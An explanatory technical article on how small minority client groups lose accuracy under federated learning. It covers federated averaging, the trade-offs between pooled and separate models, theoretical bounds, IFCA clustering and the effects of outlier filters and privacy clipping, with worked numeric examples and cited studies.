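# Accuracy loss in small minority groups under federated training: limited data and dataset complexity

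## What is federated training, and which clients form a minority?

Federated training, also called federated learning, is a way to train a machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated model to a central server, which merges the copies. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, introduced the term and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because private photos and typed messages are good training data but few people want to upload them. Organisations later adopted the idea. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) distinguishes training across devices, which can involve up to millions of clients, from training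 across organisations, which usually involves fewer than a hundred.

When most clients hold similar data and a few hold a different kind, a single merged model mostly fits the majority, while a separate model for the minority has less data to learn from. Either choice can reduce accuracy for the minority, by an amount that depends on how the server merges the models, how the groups differ and how hard the task is.

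### Federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging algorithm runs in rounds. The server first sets the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at random. In each round, it sends the current parameters to a random fraction of the clients, a tenth in most of the 2016 experiments. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches and, for each batch, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the model's error. It may go through all its data once or several times before sending its parameters back. The server then averages each parameter across the versions it receives, weighting each client by the number of examples it holds. The next round starts from this averaged model.

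Averaging two neural networks often does not give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models, each on its own 600 images. When the two models started from different random parameters, their average performed poorly. When they started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either model. Federated averaging relies on this by starting every round from a common model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, the method reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds with 100 clients of 500 images each. But those clients held random portions of one pool, so none had unusual data.

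What the procedure tries to minimise is an average too. Write F_k(w) for the average loss (a numerical measure of error) of a model with parameters w on the data of client k. If client k holds n_k examples, and all K clients together hold n, the objective is

F(w) = (n_1/n) F_1(w) + (n_2/n) F_2(w) + … + (n_K/n) F_K(w).

Now suppose that the clients fall into two groups, each with its own kind of data. Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, collect the terms group by group. If each client has enough data for its measured loss to match the loss to be expected on that kind of data, the sum shrinks to

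F(w) = a_1 R_1(w) + a_2 R_2(w),

where R_1 and R_2 are the expected losses on the two kinds of data, and a_1 is the first group's share of all the examples. When every client holds the same number of examples, that is also its share of the clients. Take 32 hospitals with equal amounts of data, two of which are unusual. The two together have a weight of 2/32, or 6.25%. If each of the two held twice as much data as any other hospital, their weight would be 4/34, or about 11.8%.

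When training settles, the weighted slopes of the two groups' losses cancel, so a_1 times the slope of R_1 equals minus a_2 times the slope of R_2. Either both slopes are zero and one model suits everybody, or a small change that lowers one group's loss raises the other's. In the second case, with 30 ordinary clients and two unusual ones, the minority's loss is 15 times as steep as the majority's. A small change in the parameters that cut the minority's loss by 0.015 would raise the majority's by 0.001, which would not improve the objective.

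Random selection makes the unusual clients' influence vary more from round to round. If the server picks three of the 32 clients each time, about 82% of rounds include neither of the two unusual ones. Their influence still averages out to their share over many rounds, but it comes only in the rounds that include them, and the rounds in between can partly undo it.

A client can use one of three kinds of model. A shared model is trained and used by all clients, as above. A group model is trained only by the clients assigned to one group. A local-only model is trained by a single client on its own data, without averaging. From shared to group to local-only models, the training data become more like the data the client will encounter, but there are fewer of them. Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020) tested all three in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*. Their algorithm, like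 others of its type, has to estimate which clients belong together, so the set of clients that train a group model (a cluster) may differ from the true group.

### What makes a group a minority

*Fair Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of hospitals that wants to train a tumour detector, where each hospital owns one of two brands of scanner. The brands produce slightly different images, for instance in how strongly a tumour contrasts with the tissue around it. If one brand is much more common, training pushes the shared model towards its images, and the hospitals with the other brand get a worse detector. Those hospitals are a minority group, meaning a smaller set of clients whose data share a distribution (which examples turn up, and how often) that differs from the majority's, even if their patients are similar to everyone else's.

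The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes several ways data can differ between clients. In feature skew, the inputs differ but the right answers stay the same, as when people write the same words with a different slant or stroke width. The scanners are another example. Feature skew is very common in practice, but few methods address it, according to *Federated Learning for distribution skewed data using sample weights* (2024). Label skew means that some answers are more frequent at one client than at another, as at a clinic that sees mostly healthy people. In concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer at different clients. Sattler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a classifier of attractive faces whose users disagree about glasses. No single model can be right for all of these users, however much data it has. Clients may also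 hold very different amounts of data, which *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) lists as quantity skew.

Clients can have different data without any of them forming a minority. McMahan and colleagues also tested their method on handwritten digits. To make the clients' data differ, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients had examples of only two digits. The clients differed from one another, but there was no small group that differed from a large one.

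A demographic minority is different from a minority of clients. Researchers who study group fairness usually ask whether a model treats people differently by race, gender or age. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, point out that one client may hold data from several such groups. Patients over 80, for example, may be a minority in every hospital of a network. Training a separate model for some of the hospitals would not help them, because no set of hospitals corresponds to that group. The two kinds of minority can coincide, as in a clinic that serves mostly one ethnic community, but this has to be checked case by case. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, also distinguish fairness between demographic groups from even performance across clients. The hospitals with the rarer scanner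 are an example of the second issue.

### Three datasets and the groups researchers make from them

Most of the experiments on small client groups use a few public image collections.

| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey-level, 28×28 pixels | 10 | 70,000, of which 60,000 for training |
| FEMNIST | Handwritten digits and letters | 62 | 805,263, from 3,550 writers |
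| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour, 32×32 pixels | 10 | 60,000, of which 50,000 for training |

MNIST has a hidden grouping by writer. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges report that half of the training images came from US Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, and that the employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to read. They mixed the two sources so that results would not depend on which one a researcher trained on. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, describes ten classes of 6,000 images each, from airplanes to trucks, and nothing in the set corresponds to a client.

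FEMNIST is the only one of the three collections that comes already divided. In *LEAF*, Caldas, Duddu and colleagues (2018) split it by writer because they thought artificial splits of MNIST and CIFAR-10 were a poor model of real federated data. Each writer is a client with about 227 images on average. The writers all differ a little from one another, though, with no obvious line between a majority and a minority.

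Researchers usually create the groups themselves, most often by rotating the images. Ghosh and colleagues split MNIST into four groups, rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and CIFAR-10 into two, upright and upside down. Recent papers still use this method. The experiments in *DFCA* (2025) use the same four angles for MNIST, and *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) reports results on rotated CIFAR-10. Rotation is useful because the true groups are known and the labels keep the same proportions in each. But a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so in MNIST the same image can have different correct labels in the upright and upside-down groups, and a shared model cannot label both groups correctly. CIFAR-10 avoids this problem because an object such as a horse is still recognizable upside down.

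In their 2020 experiments, Ghosh and colleagues applied each rotation to the whole dataset, so every group of clients had its own full set of 60,000 digits or 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The design is a good test of whether separate models help when groups differ, but it shows little about what happens to a small group, because all the groups are equal in size and none is short of data. Biswas and colleagues came closer to testing a small group by dividing the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images evenly among 32 clients, about 1,560 each, and turning the images of as few as two clients upside down. Such a minority has about 3,100 images in all.

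Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, wanted less sharply separated groups. In one typical MNIST setting, they rotated the minority's images by 0 to 25 degrees and the majority's by 25 to 50, so the most tilted minority digits look much like the least tilted majority ones. They used similar ranges for FEMNIST, after pooling the writers' images and redistributing them evenly, which removed the natural division by writer. For CIFAR-10 they changed the brightness instead, to between 0.5 and 0.8 for the minority and typically between 0.85 and 1.15 for the majority, because they considered the images more complex and rotation "not feasible". That seems inconsistent with the other studies, which rotated CIFAR-10 images by 180 degrees without difficulty, though it may be true of small, graded angles.

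The choice matters when comparing results between datasets. In the study by Jung and colleagues, MNIST had 200 clients with 250 images each, FEMNIST had 200 clients with 3,000 each, and CIFAR-10 had 100 clients with 500 each. Between MNIST and CIFAR-10, the difficulty of the images, the kind of shift, the number of clients and the data per client all change. If a minority fares worse on CIFAR-10, the images may be the reason, but the design alone cannot establish that.

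### How an average hides the gap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 clients get 65% accuracy from a shared model and two clients get 35%. The average over all 32 is

(30 × 65 + 2 × 35) / 32 = 63.1%.

Someone who saw only the 63.1% average could not tell that the model is wrong about two times in three for two of the clients. The average is lower than the majority's accuracy by the gap between the two groups times the minority's share of the clients, here 30 points times 1/16, or a little under two points. Even if the model failed on every image from the two minority clients, the average would still be 60.9%. A team that tuned its system on the average would keep a change that gained one point for each majority client and lost 14 for each minority client, because the average would rise.

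The invented figures are plausible. Biswas and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with the same division, 30 clients with upright images and two with upside-down ones. Their set-up had no central server, and clients averaged their models with those of their neighbours. Accuracy differed by more than 30 percentage points between the two groups. Biswas and colleagues note that such gaps often go unseen because papers report the average over all clients.

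Other summaries can also hide the minority's low accuracy. Caldas and colleagues ask whether an average should count every device equally or every data point equally. If the two minority clients in the invented case held half as many test images as the others, counting by data point would raise the average to 64.0%. They also recommend reporting the accuracy of the device at the 10th percentile, which exposes low accuracy when it affects a tenth of the clients. But two clients out of 32 are only 6%, so the client at the 10th percentile would be a majority client with 65%. The 35% appears only when someone calculates accuracy for each group separately, which requires knowing or guessing which clients belong to each group.

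## When is a small group better off with its own model than with the shared one?

Whether a small group is better off with its own model or the shared one depends on how much data it has, how noisy the data are, and how much they differ from the majority's data. All three effects appear in the simple problem of estimating an average.

### Estimating one number

Suppose two kinds of hospital want to know how much a drug lowers blood pressure in their own patients. The majority hospitals have measured n_A patients and the minority hospitals n_B. In both groups, patients' results vary around the group's true mean with variance s² (the expected squared distance from the mean), and the two true means differ by δ. The model is a single number, the estimated mean, and its error for the minority is its expected squared distance from the minority's true mean.

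The minority's own average has no systematic error. It misses only by chance, and its error is

s²/n_B.

The average over all patients, majority and minority together, has the error

s²/(n_A + n_B) + (n_A/(n_A + n_B))² δ².

The chance part is smaller than before because the average includes more patients. The δ² part comes from bias. On average, the pooled estimate lies a fraction n_A/(n_A + n_B) of the way from the minority's mean to the majority's, and adding majority patients moves it further from the minority's mean.

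Pooling helps the minority when the bias it adds is smaller than the chance error it removes. The chance error removed is s²/n_B − s²/(n_A + n_B), which equals s² n_A/(n_B(n_A + n_B)). Dividing by (n_A/(n_A + n_B))² leaves the condition

δ² < s² (1/n_A + 1/n_B).

If s² = 10, pooling 900 majority and 100 minority patients helps as long as δ is below about 0.33. With 990 and 10, the limit rises to about 1.0, because an estimate from ten patients alone is so noisy that pooling them with a clearly different majority can still reduce the error.

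Adding majority data barely lowers this limit on δ. With 100 minority patients, raising the majority from 900 to nine million lowers it only from 0.333 to 0.316. Knowing the majority's mean exactly helps the minority as much as s²/δ² measurements of its own, which is 40 patients if δ is 0.5.

The condition is symmetric in n_A and n_B, so the majority gains from pooling exactly when the minority does, but the size of the effect differs greatly. With 900 and 100 patients and δ = 0.5, pooling raises the minority's error from 0.100 to 0.213 and the majority's only from 0.0111 to 0.0125, which a majority hospital would hardly notice. The minority's increase is 81 times the majority's, the square of the ratio between the group sizes.

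### The best mix of two estimates

The minority need not choose between its own estimate and the pooled one. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, worked out what happens when it gives the majority's estimate a weight α and its own the weight 1 − α. Write e_0 = s²/n_B for the error of its own estimate, and e_1 = δ² + s²/n_A for the error of the majority's estimate when the minority uses it. The two estimates come from separate patients and the minority's is right on average, so the errors combine without a cross term:

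error(α) = (1 − α)² e_0 + α² e_1.

This is a parabola in α, and its lowest point is at

α* = e_0/(e_0 + e_1), where the error is (1 − α*) e_0.

For any finite sample of noisy data, e_0 is above zero, and so is the ideal weight α*. In principle, some use of the majority's data therefore always helps the minority, however different the majority is. A weight of 2α* does only as well as training alone, and a larger weight leaves the minority worse off. Pooling gives the majority a weight of n_A/(n_A + n_B), so the minority is better off with its own model when that fraction is above 2α*.

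With s² = 10, the formulas give these errors for the minority:

| Minority and majority patients | δ | Own estimate | Pooled estimate | Best mix | Weight on the majority in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 900 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.66 |
| 100 and 900 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.213 | 0.072 | 0.28 |
| 100 and 900 | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.820 | 0.091 | 0.09 |
| 10 and 990 | 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.95 |
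| 10 and 990 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.79 |
| 10 and 990 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.503 | 0.50 |

Mixing helps most when the group's own estimate and the pooled estimate have similar errors. In the last row, the two errors are nearly equal, and the mix has half the error of either.

The ideal weight depends on δ, which is unknown. The minority can estimate it by comparing its average with the majority's, but the standard error of that difference is √(s²(1/n_A + 1/n_B)), which is also the break-even difference for pooling. A significance test at the 5% level would detect a true difference of that size only about 17% of the time. A small group can therefore tell from this comparison that it is very different from the majority, but not whether it is slightly too different for pooling.

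Guessing the weight can greatly increase the group's error. In one of Grimberg and colleagues' numerical examples, the squared difference between the means is a quarter of the variance, and the group has 100 samples. The ideal weight is then 0.04, and an even split between the two estimates multiplies the group's error by 6.5. Grimberg and colleagues leave open whether any practical method can reach the ideal mix without knowing δ.

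### Which clients should share with which

With more than two parties, each also has to decide with whom to share. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, treat this as a game in which every player wants the lowest expected error for itself. The players' true means are random draws with variance σ², and μ_e is the average noise variance of a single measurement. A player knows how many samples it has but not whether its own mean is unusual. If M players with n samples each share one average, the error of each is

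μ_e/(Mn) + σ² (M − 1)/M = σ² + (μ_e/n − σ²)/M.

Adding players moves the error towards σ². A player alone has the error μ_e/n. If that is above σ², every new partner lowers it, and if it is below σ², every new partner raises it. The turning point is n = μ_e/σ². (The proof in the paper prints it once as μ_e/n, which is a slip; the lemma itself has the right value.)

In Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, μ_e = 10 and σ² = 1, so players with fewer than ten samples each do best together and players with more than ten do best alone. Three players with five samples each have an error of 2 alone, 1.5 in a pair and 1.33 as a trio. With 25 samples each, the errors are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8.

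Unequal sizes create a conflict of interest. When players a and b have five samples each and player c has 25, the small players do best as a pair, with an error of 1.5. Adding c raises their error to 1.55, even though c has more data than both of them combined, because the shared average then mostly reflects c's mean. Player c does best with exactly one small partner, with an error of 0.39 compared with 0.40 alone. That arrangement is unstable because the small partner's error is 1.72, so it would rather join the other small player. The only stable arrangement is the two small players together and c on its own.

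The general formula for a player j with n_j of the N samples is

μ_e/N + σ² × (the sum of n_i² over the other players + (N − n_j)²)/N².

For two players this is the pooled error derived above with δ² replaced by 2σ², the expected squared difference between two independent draws.

That replacement matters for a minority because the game averages over all the means a player might have had, whereas a minority group has one particular mean, which may be far from the others. If two of the five-sample players share the same true mean and the third is δ away from them, the third gains from joining them only if δ² is below 10 × (1/10 + 1/5) = 3, or δ is below about 1.7. Under the expected-value rule, it would join whatever the value of δ. Donahue and Kleinberg note that a player with an unusual mean can have a much higher error than expected.

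Letting each player mix the shared average with its own estimate removes part of the conflict. In another example, three players have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. The small players' error is 0.333 alone. It falls to 0.278 if the three share with one another and each sets its own best weight, and to 0.280 if the large player joins as well. If each player can weight every other player separately, the small players' error falls to 0.269 with all four included. A player can set any of these separate weights to zero, so it never loses by having more partners available. However, it must know μ_e and σ² to set the weights.

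### The theorem of the alternative

Means and linear regression are special cases. In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) worked out what any method could achieve for a broader class of models, given m clients with N examples in total. Each client has its own best set of parameters. R² is the average squared distance of these parameters from their mean, and plays the same role as δ². Chen and colleagues measure a model by its excess risk, which is how much more loss it has on fresh data than the client's best possible model.

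Leaving out constants, they show that federated averaging has an excess risk of at most 1/N + R², and local-only training at most m/N, which is one over the number of examples per client. These bounds have the same form as the errors of the pooled and separate averages. They also show that for any algorithm, there is some problem on which its excess risk is at least about 1/N plus the smaller of R² and m/N. So when R² is below roughly m/N, no method can beat federated averaging in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Above that threshold, the same is true of local-only training, and at the boundary it can be true of both. In practice, one can train both kinds of model, measure each on held-out data and keep the better one.

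A mixture of the shared model and the group's own model can do better than either alone, but only by a constant factor. In the mean problem, where the two models have errors e_0 and e_1, the error of the best mix is e_0 e_1/(e_0 + e_1), which is never less than half the smaller of the two. Halving the error would matter in a hospital, but it does not change the rate. Chen and colleagues caution against concluding that the two simple methods are enough in practice. The 2023 version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning*, calls the result an approximate alternative. It adds that federated averaging followed by further training on each client's own data is also rate-optimal under extra conditions.

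Because R² is an average over clients, it can be small even when a few clients are far from the mean. Take 32 clients with equal data, of which 30 have the same best parameters and two have best parameters a distance d away. The average squared distance from the common mean is about 0.06 d², but each of the two unusual clients has a squared distance of about 0.88 d², fifteen times as much. R² can therefore be well below the threshold even though those two clients would be better off training alone. Chen and colleagues also prove a version for individual clients, in which every client must lie within R of the mean, so the most distant client determines R. Neither version accounts for group structure. If the two unusual clients share a distribution, they could train a model together on twice the data each has alone, but the worst case includes networks in which no such partner exists.

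The theorem also assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and the theorem's lower bound assumes clients of roughly equal size. Neural networks violate the assumption about the loss because theirs has many low points. Two networks can also behave identically with very different parameters, for instance when the same internal units appear in a different order, so the distance between parameters no longer measures how different two clients' tasks are.

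Sharing may be more attractive with neural networks than the theory suggests. A single number cannot equal two different means, but a large enough network can learn to label both upright and upside-down horses, because the image shows which way up the horse is. The bias from sharing therefore depends partly on the network's size, and a large enough network retains it only where the same image needs different labels, as with a 6 and an upside-down 9. Early layers may also learn to detect edges and textures that are useful to both groups. However, averaging networks that have diverged during local training is cruder than pooling data and can itself reduce accuracy.

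### What happens with neural networks as local data grow

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring, on real data, the point where a group's own model overtakes the shared one. The researchers used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems: the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 77 million parameters to predict the next event in a patient's record. Simple classifiers then used its internal summary of the first 24 hours to predict 12 later outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. The researchers trained local models on growing numbers of local records and compared each with a federated model trained only on records from the other two health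 systems.

The federated model trained elsewhere generally did better than local models when local records were fewest. The local models became competitive after about 3,000 examples and eventually matched or overtook it. The crossover point varied with the health system and the measure of accuracy. Local models needed more data in some comparisons using PR-AUC, which puts more weight on finding rare outcomes.

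When each site used all its training data, about 15,400 stays in the smallest set, sharing made almost no difference. The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above one who did not. The best federated model, trained at all three sites, scored 0.001 higher than the local model in Chicago, 0.002 lower at Northwestern and 0.008 lower in Boston. Plain federated averaging also scored 0.011 to 0.024 lower than the same network trained on pooled records, so averaging lost part of the potential gain from sharing.

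The accuracy a site loses by using another site's model also depends on the type of model and how long it is trained. When Burkhart and colleagues moved a model trained at one health system to another, the longer-trained transformer lost 0.025 of ROC-AUC on average, while LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, lost 0.079. After one pass through the data, a model from Northwestern, which had three times as much data as Chicago, matched Chicago's own model on Chicago patients, with both at 0.770. After five passes, with some changes to the training method, Chicago's own model reached 0.801 and Northwestern's 0.776. Northwestern's extra data was enough to match the local model only while both models were undertrained.

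The 3,000 figure does not carry over to other tasks. *Heterogeneity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning for Industrial Predictive Analytics* (2026) reports a simulation in which clients had 5 to 15 training samples each. Federated methods clearly beat local training up to about ten samples per client, and beyond that the local models became comparable. Chicago's 15,400 stays also make up about 18% of their network, a larger share than most minorities have.

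*Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) compares the shared model with a model trained only on each client's own data. In next-word prediction on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users, each with 150 to 500 posts, the local model was more accurate for 7,377 users (9.2%). On CIFAR-10, split among 100 clients with moderately different mixtures of classes, the local model was more accurate for only one client. Clients there had 500 images on average, which is few for training an 11-million-parameter network from scratch.

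The Reddit users who did better alone tended to use few, simple words in sentences very unlike other people's, and one repeated the same two words over and over. They did not have more data. This fits the formula for the mean, in which a small s² lowers the difference δ at which a group should leave the pool. Repetitive text is easy to learn, which corresponds to a small s². A small group with simple data can therefore be better off alone at a smaller δ than a larger group with a hard task.

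Local-only training looks much weaker when clients can also adapt the shared model by training it further on their own data. Yu and colleagues tried several ways of adapting it, and when each user got the one that worked best for them, only 28 of about 79,000 users still did better with a model trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, no users did. Adaptation is the neural-network counterpart of the best mix, since the client starts from the majority's estimate and moves partway towards its own.

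### Outlier filters and clipping

Plain averaging at least gives unusual clients' updates their full weight. Many federated systems limit each client's influence to protect the model against faulty or malicious clients or to protect privacy, and these limits also affect unusual clients with honest data.

Outlier filters replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot move far. In the earlier example of 30 ordinary clients and two unusual ones, plain averaging settles where the minority's slope is 15 times the majority's and points the other way. If each majority client's update there raises a certain parameter by 0.01 and each minority client's update lowers it by 0.15, the average is zero and the parameter does not change. The median of the 32 values is 0.01, so a server that takes the median moves the parameter in the majority's direction, and would do so even if each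 minority update lowered it by 15. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values discards both minority updates.

Differentially private training limits how much a model can reveal about any one participant, and its usual first step is clipping. If a client's update is longer than a chosen bound C, the server or the client shortens it to length C. The server then adds random noise. In the same example, let C equal the length of a majority update. Clipping cuts each minority update to a fifteenth of its length, so the minority's updates no longer offset the majority's. The model then moves until the majority's updates have shrunk to C/15, which leaves it close to the majority's optimum.

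Yu and colleagues measured the effect of both on their two tasks. The figures are the share of clients for whom a local-only model was more accurate than the shared one, before any adaptation:

| How the server combined updates | Reddit users | CIFAR-10 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.2% | 1% |
| Clipping and noise | 21.2% | 11% |
| Median | 52.2% | 34% |

Under median aggregation, most Reddit users would have done better with their own model than with the shared one. Adaptation helped here as well, but 18.7% of the users it was applied to still did worse than with their own model. Yu and colleagues suspect that the median kept these users from contributing anything to the shared model, which made it a poor starting point for adaptation.

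*On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), a later and broader test of filters, found a similar pattern. All six filters it tested on three image datasets made results less even between groups than weighted averaging did, with or without an attack. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined systems that try to help badly served clients by enlarging their updates. A filter that screens updates by size alone cannot tell these honest updates from an attack. Their own filter also compares updates with a small set of trusted labelled examples, and it rejected at most 9.7% of the honest submissions with high loss. Its guarantees cover clients with different mixtures of classes, but not clients whose images look different.

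Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness*, tested eight standard rules for combining members' updates, using data from real groups of four to six hospitals or regions. The unweighted filters reduced the influence of whichever member sent the most unusual updates, regardless of size. On heart-disease data this was the smallest member, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the training records, but on breast-cancer and skin-lesion data it was the larger members. Weighting by sample size does not solve the problem. In the skin-lesion data one centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so a weighted median returns that centre's update, and the other five centres, including one with 1.9% of the images, have no influence.

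The evidence on how clipping affects minorities comes mainly from ordinary private training, which clips each example's gradient (the change that would reduce the loss) instead of each client's update. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) attributes the extra harm to minority groups to their often larger gradients, which lose more when clipped to a common length. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) shows that clipping can also change the direction of the combined gradient in federated training. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) describes adjusting the clipping limit during training as the leading remedy. A looser limit preserves more of the minority's influence but requires more noise for the same privacy, and a group with few clients has the least data to average out that noise.

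## How is a separate model for a small group trained, and where does it go wrong?

Training a separate model for a small group first requires working out which clients belong to it, without comparing their data directly. In the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), developed by Ghosh and colleagues, each client tries several models and trains the one that fits its data best. Later work on group models often builds on IFCA.

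### One round of IFCA

The user first sets k, the number of groups. The server creates k models with different starting parameters, and each round then has four steps:

1. The server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them all k models.
2. Each client calculates the average loss of every model on its own data and picks the model with the lowest. This is its guess about which group it belongs to.
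3. The client trains only that model on its own data, for a few steps, and sends it back with a note of which one it is.
4. The server averages the copies of each model separately. A model that no client picked stays as it was.

With k = 1 this is plain federated averaging. Clients choose again each time they take part, so a client that starts in the wrong cluster can still move. Each client must receive k times as much data and evaluate k models.

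The method has one clear advantage for a minority whose clients the server rarely selects. In rounds without any minority clients, a shared model drifts towards the majority, but the minority's group model stays unchanged as long as no majority client picks it.

Ghosh and colleagues describe a second version, in which clients send back gradients and the server takes the training step. For each model, the server adds up the gradients from the clients that picked it, then divides the sum by the number of all clients taking part. A group with 5% of the clients therefore moves its model a twentieth as far per round as it would if it trained alone with the same step size. Their theory covers this version, but their image experiments use the first.

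### What the theory says about the smallest group

The theory has two parts, one for linear regression and one for any smooth, strongly convex loss (the bowl-shaped kind). Let p be the smallest group's share of the clients, m the number of clients, n′ the number of examples each client uses in a round, d the number of parameters and σ the noise level. In the linear case, the distance between a trained group model and the group's best parameters is at most a constant times

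(σ/p) √(d/(m n′)),

plus a term for clients that pick the wrong model, which shrinks exponentially as n′ grows. Even a method that knew the true groups could not guarantee an error below roughly σ √(d/(p m n′)) for the smallest group, leaving out a logarithm. The proved error therefore grows as 1/p and the unavoidable error as 1/√p.

For general losses, the number of rounds grows as 1/p, and the main error term grows much faster as p shrinks than it does in the linear case. The table compares a group with half the clients to one with a twentieth.

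| Quantity | Type of loss | Grows as | Increase from p = 0.5 to p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved error | Linear regression | 1/p | 10 times |
| Unavoidable error | Linear regression | 1/√p | 3.2 times |
| Rounds needed | General | 1/p | 10 times |
| Proved error | General | 1/p^2.5 | 316 times |

The proved errors are upper limits, so a small group may do better. If every client chose correctly, a linear group model would be an ordinary regression on the group's pooled data, and its error would grow in proportion to 1/√p. The rest of the increase in the proved limits comes from either allowing for wrong choices or a proof that is looser than necessary.

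In the linear result, a small group needs no extra rounds because the step size is proportional to 1/p, which cancels the division by the total number of clients. But the same step size applies to every group. With shares of 5% and 95%, the majority's effective step is 19 times the minority's. A step that halves the minority model's distance from its optimum would move the majority's model past its own optimum, leaving it 8.5 times as far away as before. The theorem states that every group's error roughly halves each round, but one step size can achieve this only if the largest group is at most three times the size of the smallest. Averaging models within each cluster, as in the first version of IFCA, avoids the problem because the server divides by the number of clients in that cluster.

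The theorem's other conditions are also hard for a minority to meet. Constants aside, the smallest group needs at least log m clients, which is about 3.5 when m is 32, so two unusual hospitals would be too few. The group also needs at least as many examples in each round as the model has parameters, which is impossible with a few thousand images and a network with millions of parameters. The required distance between groups grows as the smallest group shrinks, again in proportion to 1/p. Each starting model must also lie within a quarter of the distance between the two closest groups' best parameters, and Ghosh and colleagues leave open how to find such a start.

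### Accuracy on rotated digits and photographs

Ghosh and colleagues tested IFCA on MNIST with four rotations and on CIFAR-10 with two. For MNIST they used a network with a single hidden layer of 200 units, and for CIFAR-10 a small convolutional network, the usual kind for images. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The figures are average test accuracy in percent:

| Data | Clients | Images per client | IFCA | Shared model | Local-only model |
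|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 4,800 | 50 | 94.2 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 2,400 | 100 | 95.1 | 88.7 | 73.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 1,200 | 200 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 80.1 |
| Rotated CIFAR-10 | 200 | 500 | 81.5 | 77.9 | 34.0 |

The three MNIST rows divide the same 240,000 images among fewer and fewer clients. Local-only models gain nearly 17 points when each client's data grow from 50 to 200 images, while IFCA gains only one point because its group models already learn from the whole group's images. On CIFAR-10, 500 images are far too few for a local-only model. The gap between IFCA and the shared model is 3.6 points there, smaller than the 5.5 to 7.5 points on MNIST.

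All the groups in the table were equal in size, so its results do not cover a minority group. Ghosh and colleagues' simulations with linear models also used equal groups.

The clusters in these experiments are also unusually clean. Ghosh and colleagues mention that another team tried a very similar algorithm on FEMNIST, the collection of handwriting from real writers. The algorithm did better than the shared model but worse than several other methods. They think this may be because the writers don't fall into clear clusters, and they advise choosing a method to suit the data.

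### How clients end up with the wrong model

A client chooses a model based on its own data, however large its group is. In the blood-pressure example, suppose there are two models, each exactly equal to the true mean of one group, and a client picks the one that fits its own patients better. It chooses wrongly when its sample average is closer to the other group's mean. With s² = 10 and the two means 1 apart, a client with 50 patients chooses wrongly about 13% of the time.

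With 900 majority and 100 minority patients, the break-even distance, beyond which the minority does better with its own model than with pooling, was about 0.33. If the minority consists of two hospitals with 50 patients each, each hospital would pick the wrong model about 35% of the time at that distance, even if both models were perfect. So a group can differ enough to benefit from its own model well before its hospitals can reliably tell which model is theirs.

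A client that joins the wrong cluster also causes a larger error when that cluster is small. If one majority client joins the two-client minority cluster, it supplies a third of the data and moves the estimated mean by δ/3, whereas one minority client joining 30 majority clients moves their estimated mean by only δ/31.

The early rounds are worse because no model fits anyone yet. Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi (2025), in *Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning*, illustrate the problem with four clients and a model that is a single number. The clients' losses are lowest at −6, −5, 5 and 6, and rise with the squared distance from there. Suppose the two models start at −13 and 0. All four clients are closer to 0, so they all pick the second model. Their updates cancel exactly, the model stays at 0, and nobody ever trains the first one. (The paper starts the first model at −11,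 but the client at −6 would then pick it, and the clusters would sort themselves out.)

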